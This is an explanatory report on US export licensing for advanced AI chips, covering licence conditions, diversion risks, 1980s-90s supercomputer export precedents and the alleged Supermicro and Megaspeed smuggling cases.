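# Security conditions in US chip export licensing: stopping diversion to China while allowing sales to partner countries

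## How US chip export licences work and how chips are diverted

The United States restricts exports of the computer chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It wants to keep these chips away from China while letting American companies continue to sell them to most other countries. It pursues both aims through export licences, which are government permissions for particular sales, usually with duties attached called licence conditions. The seller may have to find out who owns the buyer, and the buyer may have to guard the building that houses the chips, let inspectors in and ask permission before reselling anything. Most licence conditions exist to prevent diversion, which is the movement of a lawfully exported item to a place, owner or use that the licence or the rules do not allow.

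The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US chip export rules. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, reexport (sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfer (handing it to a new holder within the same country). An AI server can go through several of these steps before anyone switches it on, and a smuggler can divert it at any one of them.

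### Why Washington restricts AI chips

The present controls began in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule put new controls on advanced chips and computers containing them, and separately on goods meant for a supercomputer in China. BIS pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology. On this view, the army may benefit from a chip sold to a Chinese internet company.

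The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) specified what that benefit might be in a 2024 press release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. It listed faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics, along with radar, jamming, signals intelligence (the interception of communications) and the surveillance of citizens. The worry extends to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because developers train them on large numbers of these chips and the models could help design weapons. The concern is mostly about what the chips make possible, because the same server can train a shopping recommender or a targeting system and no one can tell which from the hardware.

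A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the first rule had left gaps. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, reported that some chips just under the 2022 limits were nearly as good as controlled chips for training AI models. It also cited credible press reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS therefore tightened the technical limits, extended the licence requirement to many more countries and began to consider where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. Most later rules build on that structure.

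Whether denying China these chips achieves much is disputed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that controls can delay Chinese AI development but cannot decisively block it. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that built competitive language models with a mixture of chips from before the ban, later imports and smuggled hardware. But DeepSeek's partial reliance on smuggled chips also suggests that the controls had some effect, since the laboratory was presumably short of lawful ones.

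### How the rules measure a chip

To control powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, the step that dominates AI work. The industry counts that step as two operations, which is why there is a 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length keeps the score about the same whichever format the manufacturer advertises. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If different formats give different totals, the highest one counts.

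Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates the H100's speed from its hardware. The chip has 528 tensor cores, circuits that each perform 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, that comes to about 494.7 trillion steps a second, so the TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,830. Lockwood gives 1,978.9 trillion operations a second for the 8-bit format, and multiplying by 8 gives the same TPP.

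NVIDIA's sales literature lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which would put the TPP near 31,700. That speed assumes "sparsity", meaning that half the values are zeros and the chip skips them. BIS counts only dense calculations, in which no values are skipped, so the lower TPP figure is the correct one.

The classification that matters is 3A090, an entry on the US list of controlled goods. Its thresholds appear in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

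| Classification | A chip falls under it if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| 3A090.a | or TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and performance density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | or TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An H100's TPP is more than three times the top threshold. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's modern logic circuitry. BIS added this measure in 2023 because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. For example, a hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of this circuitry has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. With 500 square millimetres it falls under 3A090.b, and with 800 it falls under neither.

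Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, fall outside these two categories unless their TPP reaches 4,800. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain controlled chips. An "advanced AI chip" therefore means a chip, or a server containing one, that falls under either entry.

### Why US rules apply to chips from Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made elsewhere. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produced over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States, and ordinary export law would largely not cover that shipment.

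The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers chips made abroad with the foreign direct product rule. In outline, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where a major component, such as a key production machine, is itself the direct product of such technology. Advanced chip factories rely heavily on American design software and equipment, so their output meets this description. The rule has several versions for different kinds of goods. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets them out in a table by technology used, product made and destination or user.

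In 2023 BIS widened the version for advanced computing from China and Macau to a long list of destinations, and to any country if a party to the deal, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that its destination scope is now worldwide.

Whether a sale of an item covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on the item's classification, where it is going, who will use it and what for, according to *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

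### When a sale needs a licence

Destination is the easiest test to apply, because BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules nearly always name Macau alongside D:5. Since 2023, exporting an advanced AI chip to any of these destinations has required a licence unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. This change brought Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under the requirement.

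The requirement is the same across the D groups, but the odds of getting a licence are very different. For a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5, BIS set a presumption of approval. For China, Macau and the rest of D:5 it set a presumption of denial, though in January 2026 it moved some chips for China to case-by-case review. A worldwide licence requirement, issued in January 2025, never came into force in practice. BIS rescinded it in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries needing a licence. (Readers of that rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older ones have "AI", after an executive order changed the term.)

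BIS uses an ultimate-parent test to cover cases such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin, which a list of restricted destinations would miss. A sale needs a licence, wherever the buyer is located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS introduced the test in November 2023 and moved it to another part of the EAR in January 2025. It then announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, and sellers began to ask whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed that it does in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a one-page notice dated 31 May. That exporters had to ask a year after the announcement suggests that these rules are hard to follow even for companies that want to comply.

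Some uses also require a licence. The 2022 rule covered supercomputers in China, other provisions cover military users, and the November 2026 rule adds data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies large amounts of computing power over a network.

The ultimate-parent test in its original form, and many of the controls on use, depend on what the seller "knows". BIS counts a high degree of likelihood as knowledge, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out gets no protection. BIS also publishes "red flags", circumstances that oblige a seller to ask more questions before going ahead. One of the five it added in 2023 is a customer already known to make things for companies in China that work on supercomputers. Another arises when a buyer with a Chinese parent asks a factory to make a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips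 use. The factory should presume that the chip needs a licence until it can show otherwise.

This leaves much of the work of detecting diversion to private companies. It also gives smugglers a reason to focus on deceiving the seller. A convincing website, a plausible local director and a signed statement of use may be enough to keep an honest seller from knowing about the diversion.

### Licences, licence exceptions and validated end users

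A licence is one of three forms of permission a company can get, and it covers the transaction described in the application. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as they stood in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required applicants for the most powerful chips to submit a purchase order and state the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the goods. BIS generally limited the licence to the quantity on the order, so a trader could not get approval for a thousand chips and then look for customers.

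A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that sellers can use without applying, provided they meet its terms. The 2023 rule created one called Notified Advanced Computing for less powerful data-centre chips and for powerful chips not meant for data centres. The seller needs a written purchase order and may not supply a military user. For sales to China and the other D:5 destinations, the seller must also notify BIS in advance, and BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object.

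The third form is validated end user status, for which BIS examines the buyer. A foreign company that passes can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS opened this route to data centres in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that the data centre must meet strict physical and cyber security requirements up front, and American exporters then don't have to file repeated individual applications. Because the buyer has to do so much at the start, the route suits an operator planning to buy chips for years much better than a university that wants one cluster.

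### What the conditions require

Conditions that apply before shipment mostly involve paperwork. The seller checks the customer's identity, traces its ownership and obtains a statement of what the chips are for and where they will be. Some conditions limit the quantity. The January 2026 rule on chips for China, as published in the Federal Register, caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the amount sold for use in the United States. The great advantage of checks at this stage is that the seller can still refuse to send the chips, but they are weakened by the fact that nearly all the information comes from the buyer or someone the buyer has hired.

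The conditions at the site cover guards, locks, access records and network security. They are partly meant to stop outsiders from breaking into the systems, physically or over a network, but they also help prevent diversion, because it is harder to remove a rack of servers from a building where someone logs every entry.

After delivery, the holder may have to report on the chips, admit officials for an end-use check (a visit or enquiry to confirm that the goods are where they should be) and get permission before reselling or renting them out. Rental needs its own condition because a customer can use a chip remotely from another continent. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the 2026 licences for China require the licensee to disclose prospective remote users and keep unauthorised ones out.

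These later duties bear most directly on diversion and are the hardest to enforce. By the time someone breaks one, the chips are abroad and the exporter has been paid. Tang and Tran point out that once chips are in China, owners can redirect them, shell companies can hide who benefits, and American officials have little leverage. A partner country's government may well cooperate, so the same condition can be much more effective there.

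### One server, from designer to data centre

Suppose that a data centre in Southeast Asia orders a server with eight H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 126,600. Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC manufactures it. TSMC's customer is a well-known American company, so the risk at the manufacturing stage is small. The risk is larger when an unfamiliar design firm places the order, because the firm may be a front. CSIS reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC this way. The important checks are therefore who the designer is, who owns it, and whether the chip is more powerful than described in its datasheet.

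The finished chips go to a server maker, which may assemble and test the machine in yet another country. If that country is on the licence list, this work could need a licence. To keep legitimate factories running, BIS issued a temporary general licence in 2023 for companies with no headquarters or parent in the listed countries. It let them continue assembling and testing there if the final users were elsewhere. BIS also required exporters to print the 3A090 or 4A090 classification on the commercial invoice, so that foreign companies later in the supply chain would recognise what they had received. The label helps careful recipients but doesn't stop smugglers, who can discard the invoice.

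Next the server maker sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller. Control is most easily lost at this stage. Nvidia has a contract with the server maker and perhaps with the distributor, but it may never have heard of the reseller. Its information about the final user comes through two or three other firms, each of which earns money if the sale goes ahead. The reseller might name a real data centre as the customer and ship the machine to China, or sell to a local company that a Chinese parent owns through a couple of holding companies. Both are violations, but they can look like legitimate sales to Nvidia, and if sales to that country need no licence, no official will have reviewed the transaction beforehand.

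If the server arrives, responsibility for it can be split again. BIS has acknowledged that different parties at one site may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, run its cyber security and use the computing power. For the validated end user programme, it asks the equipment owner to apply. But the owner may be a leasing company with no staff on site, so its promise to keep the server in its rack depends on another party honouring a contract. An inspector who finds the server there in March also can't be certain that it will still be there in June. Even if the server stays where it is, its owner can be sold to a new parent company and so no longer pass the ultimate-parent test.

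In the last step, the operator rents out the server's time without moving the server, possibly to a cloud company that rents it on. According to CSIS, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor from the same location. Regulators can limit how much computing power a restricted customer may rent, but customers can divide their work among several providers. Some of the specialists Tang and Tran consulted thought the limit might have to be ten times lower to catch a job that could run on ten separate clusters. For chips abroad, the November 2026 rule places the duty on whoever holds them at the time. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to later transfers and changes of use even if the holder had no part in the original sale.

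### What the checks cost honest buyers

Every check along this route also burdens lawful buyers and sellers. BIS estimates that the paperwork for an application takes 29.4 minutes, which is unlikely to include tracing the shareholders of a customer's customer. In comments on the 2022 rule, which BIS summarised in its 2023 rule, one company said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the controls, and that other firms would either break them unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Over-compliance is easy to overlook because BIS has no record of the sales that suppliers avoid out of caution. BIS did not accept that its rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations.

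Commenters and BIS disagreed most sharply over how much notice companies should get before new rules take effect. Commenters wanted more, but BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers that long to stockpile equipment. That is a fair answer, but short notice means that honest companies sometimes have to comply with a rule before they have worked out what it requires.

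For foreign governments, the larger drawback may be a loss of sovereignty. Reports to Washington, American inspectors and limits on whom a local company may serve all give another state a say in how a country runs its computing. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly out of concern about American control through its software. It expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to gain if buyers come to see American chips as tools of enforcement. For now, a buyer who wants the most powerful chips has few other places to go, but the American position depends on that lack of alternatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States is committed to the worldwide adoption of its technology, and a buyer who goes elsewhere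 to avoid the conditions is no longer subject to any of them. Tang and Tran see the same danger with China, where each extra layer of monitoring may shorten the period in which Chinese companies depend on American chips.

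## Supercomputer sales in the 1980s and 1990s

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1980s with supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day. Foreign customers wanted them for weather forecasting and engineering, and American officials worried that a buyer might use one to design nuclear weapons. In the best-known case, the Indian government bought one from Cray Research, an American company.

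### A Cray for India's weather forecasters

India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon. The machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on less powerful machines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. But the Soviet Union was India's main arms supplier, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Officials in Washington feared that the technology would leak to Moscow or that Indian scientists would use it for defence work.

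American negotiators proposed that Americans operate the computer and that inspectors be free to visit unannounced. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but the Monitor reported that Washington was widely believed to have dropped both demands. In a March 1987 letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, President Ronald Reagan said the agreement was a satisfactory basis for the export (National Security Archive 1987).

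As a further compromise, India got Cray's single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable", although both used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987). India signed the contract, and another for software and hardware maintenance, on 5 May 1988, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988).

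The conditions were strict in practice. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, wrote that the computer at the forecasting centre in New Delhi stayed under "direct US security" until 1994, and that Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research. In March 1993 the Washington Post journalist Stuart Auerbach, citing the Indian press, reported that staff had turned away engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles (reprinted on a Cray history website in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, 2021). Cray cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. It is good evidence that staff enforced the access rules, though it is a single incident and Cray wanted to sell more computers.

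The next sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and American officials then spent two years arguing over how to keep it from being used for weapons work. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. When Auerbach wrote about it, the computer was standing in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used its insides to test spare parts. No other customer wanted it because its technology was 11 years old.

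By then India had built its own supercomputer, the Param. UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, names the delays over the weather Cray as a major motive for the national supercomputer programme that India began in 1987. The programme's engineers made the Param by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that it cost $350,000 and that the latest model had 28 times the power of the Cray India had agreed to buy. India could use the Param for nuclear research without anyone's permission, and it sold two to research institutes in Russia.

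Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had succeeded because it forced India to build its own supercomputers. His view has some support, because the Param was an imperfect substitute. An engineer who had helped move the weather programme onto it told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. The Param's developers disagreed, and the engineer by then worked for Cray's parent company. Even India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computers, was planning to buy a Cray in 1996.

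### Country tiers and speed limits

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced much of this bargaining with a table. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, measured computers by "composite theoretical performance", a forerunner of TPP. The unit was the MTOPS, or one million theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into one of four tiers:

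| Tier | Examples | What a seller could export without applying for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Any computer |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, China, Pakistan, Russia | Up to 2,000 MTOPS, or up to 7,000 for civilian users and uses |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Rules varied by country, with a general policy of denial |

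(India was in a restricted tier again in the short-lived country system of 2025, as the legal website Just Security notes.)

Officials based the limits on two judgments. They expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available on world markets within two years, and they believed machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had significant strategic uses. For sales of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, the exporter had to decide whether the customer was civilian and keep a record of the sale, but no official reviewed the customer beforehand.

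For computers above the limits, a licence could require the buyer to sign a safeguard plan. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, contains a later version of the standard text. In it, the buyer promised to keep the computer in a secure building, monitor it around the clock and retain usage logs for two years. The buyer's security staff had to inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the licence terms. American officials could visit at short notice and examine the logs and software. The buyer also needed permission to resell the machine, upgrade it or let anyone run programs on it remotely. According to separate guidance from the bureau, each remote site with full access might have to sign its own addendum. For most commercial buyers, though, the standard plan required only a signed certification.

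These security plans were required only for exports that needed a licence, so raising the licensing threshold could also remove the safeguards. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a computer sale that an American review group had refused to approve because the site was closed to outsiders. After the policy changed, machines below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, and the sale went ahead even though no American could visit the site.

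### Chelyabinsk-70 and Changsha

Two sales exposed the weakness of letting exporters judge their own customers. FreightWaves' *California Shipper Fined $1 Million for Illegal Computer Exports* reports that in 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sent four Challenge L systems to a Russian institute in Snezhinsk. The institute was Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main laboratories for designing nuclear warheads. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Rein In Technology Exports*, each computer performed more than four billion operations a second, or 4,000 MTOPS. At that speed, exporters needed no licence to sell to a civilian customer but did need one to sell to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

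The buyer had said it would model water pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had relied on those statements, and its chief executive admitted "errors in judgment" in not asking the right questions. The company also said it did not know the site was nuclear, but a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the site's product line in 1995 as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

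Companies that applied for export licences initially fared worse than those that did not. IBM and Convex applied to sell to Russian weapons laboratories, and the administration returned their applications without approving or denying them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of a 1997 congressional hearing. IBM's Russian subsidiary then sold computers to agents for the other main laboratory, Arzamas-16. IBM paid an $8.5 million criminal fine over sales worth $2.1 million, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). Silicon Graphics did not plead guilty until 6 January 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003). It paid a $1 million criminal fine and the maximum civil penalty of $182,000, which also covered violations involving other countries.

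The other case was closer to modern chip smuggling. A Hong Kong reseller sold a computer made by Sun Microsystems, another Californian company, to a civilian scientific institute in Beijing, but the machine went to an institute in Changsha with links to the Chinese military. Unlike Silicon Graphics, Sun had the wrong name for its customer. American officials learned of the diversion in 1997 and got the computer back later that year.

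### Congress orders notices and inspections

Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which President Bill Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. Section 1211, reprinted in the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If a reviewing agency objected, the sale needed a licence. The act also ordered the Commerce Department to carry out post-shipment verification, an end-use check on each computer after delivery. Advance notice would probably have stopped the Chelyabinsk sale, since the government's nuclear specialists would have recognised the customer. A visit to Beijing would have shown that Sun's computer was missing.

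The workload was larger than officials had expected. A Commerce official had estimated that American companies exported about two such computers a week, but the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor and now the Government Accountability Office, counted 390 in fiscal 1998, or between seven and eight a week. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that the government had let most of 938 proposed exports go ahead without a licence. It also reports that Commerce had verified 104 of the 390 exported computers, about 27 per cent, all with favourable results. Those results are mildly reassuring, but they don't cover the other 286 machines, and a country with something to hide is likely to be slower to admit inspectors.

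In a 2004 report, the GAO reviewed checks in countries of concern on all kinds of goods with both civilian and military uses. It found that Commerce had completed 428 checks in fiscal 2000 to 2002, covering about 6 per cent of the exports, and that China in particular limited access to the places where the goods went, according to FreightWaves. A second FreightWaves article reported that 325 of the checks had favourable results. Commerce put conditions on 99 per cent of licences, but inspectors frequently did not check them and lacked the technical training to judge compliance. Many did not know which conditions applied, according to the Arms Control Association's account of the report.

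The problem continued after the supercomputer checks. When Commerce later offered validated end user status to Chinese companies, GAO found that the department had no agreement with China on visiting the companies' sites, eWeek reported. Commerce replied that it could rely on a classified agreement from 2004.

The new law caused delay and uncertainty for legitimate buyers. In February 1998 Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that it had immediately affected the Indian weather service's plan to replace its old Cray with a new one.

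### Why the thresholds kept rising

The act let the president raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit, and presidents did so repeatedly. By March 2002, the reporting requirement for Tier 3 verifications applied only above 85,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 2002), more than 40 times the original level. In December 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the general control level for computers from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (*High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). Below that level, sellers needed a licence only for embargoed and sanctioned countries.

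The main reason was that ordinary computers had caught up. In explaining the next review after 1995, officials cited servers and workstations that manufacturers sold by the million. In 1996 officials had wanted limits that would last 18 to 24 months, but by this review they wanted a policy that would last "at least six months", according to text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment*.

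GAO doubted that the government had justified loosening the controls. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study that lacked enough evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. In its review of the 1999 increase in the limit, GAO objected that officials had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". When the administration justified another increase in December 2001, GAO warned that countries of concern would be able to buy computers that they had struggled to build themselves. These are fair criticisms of the reasoning, but a limit low enough to cover common office servers would have been very hard to enforce.

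In April 2006 BIS replaced the MTOPS formula and removed the section of the regulations devoted to high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Parts of the scheme remained. In 2016 the president still reported a new threshold to Congress under the 1998 act, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* shows. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed safeguard plan with licence applications for high-performance computers going to Tier 3, a few lines above the requirements for AI chips.

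### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Commerce fell behind when it had 390 computers to check, whereas the allegations about Huawei and TSMC alone involve more than two million chips. This difference in scale is partly offset because AI chips are usually concentrated in data centres, where one visit can cover thousands. But an inspector could see at once whether a Cray was there, because it was a single, conspicuous machine. A few missing servers are much harder to notice in a large data centre, and a smuggler can add them to a cluster somewhere else.

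Pooling computing power was already a problem in the 1990s. The 1996 review mentioned software that could spread difficult problems across networks of computers, and the Param similarly combined cheap parts. A buyer of AI chips can likewise accumulate computing power through several modest purchases. A safeguard plan could forbid the owner of a supercomputer to expand it, but with AI chips, there may be no single seller who knows what the buyer already has.

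Use is also harder to monitor at a commercial data centre than it was at a weather centre, where nearly every job was a forecast, so a missile calculation stood out. A commercial data centre may run work for thousands of customers, and few of them would let a guard read their programs. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* quotes a US official who made the same objection to a Cray sale to Israel in the 1990s, saying safeguards were "impossible with such wide access".

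The United States has more control over supply now than it did then. India could build the Param supercomputer from parts anyone could buy, but most of the world's advanced chips are now made by TSMC, which depends on American technology to make them. That helps explain why BIS could tighten its chip limits in 2023, while its predecessors kept loosening theirs.

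## The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases and the scale of smuggling

The two largest alleged diversions of AI chips involve about 130,000 processors in total, compared with a single Sun computer in the Changsha case of 1997. The 130,000 figure comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. One alleged diversion centres on Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and the other on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. One participant in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty, but no defendant has yet stood trial, so most details of both cases are still allegations.

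### Supermicro's sales to "Company-1"

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker and "fixer". The department did not name the server maker, but Fortune (2026) identified it as Supermicro. Fortune also reported that the servers in the case contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, both more capable than the H100. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

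Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence for exports to China.

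The widely reported figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued the diversions to China for only one period of about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers, a fifth of the total, went there. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, they also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, because Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

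Officials may never have had to approve these orders, because Company-1 may well have been in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, and in 2024 and 2025 sales to those countries needed no licence on grounds of destination. If so, checking the customer was left to Supermicro's compliance team. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives gave the team false records showing Company-1 as the end user. An end-use statement offers little protection if the seller's own managers help to falsify it.

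A question about data centre capacity would have been harder to evade. Eighty thousand processors need a very large data centre and enough power to run it. If Company-1 had no such site, a compliance officer might have found out before the servers left Taiwan by asking for the address and the electricity contract.

Supermicro carried out a site visit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had prepared for it by staging thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled some of the replicas and set them out again for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing so.

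An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels sees only what the holder has put on display. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would probably have exposed the replicas. But the audit came about three months after the $510 million shipments, so even a perfect audit could only have prevented later losses. According to Epoch AI, BIS placed a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public.

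Supermicro said in March that the alleged conduct was "a contravention of the company's policies and compliance controls", CFO Dive reported. If the allegations are true, the description is fair, because much of the deception was aimed at the company's own compliance staff. However, Fortune noted that Supermicro had broken export rules before.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and one of obstructing justice, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Sun thereby admitted that there was a conspiracy, but the plea does not prove what part Liaw or Chang played in it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel reports that Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.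 Chang remains a fugitive.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference, about 50,000 processors or 37 per cent of the imports, is the estimate of how many Megaspeed may have diverted.

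An inventory gap is weaker evidence of diversion than a shipping record. Some of the equipment could have been in transit, in storage or with a lawful buyer, and a rack of servers may be counted differently in customs records and in a site inventory. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed has said it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business", according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

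Prosecutors connected the two cases on 8 December 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new version of the Supermicro indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The indictment alleges that Shao used several companies as a front to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

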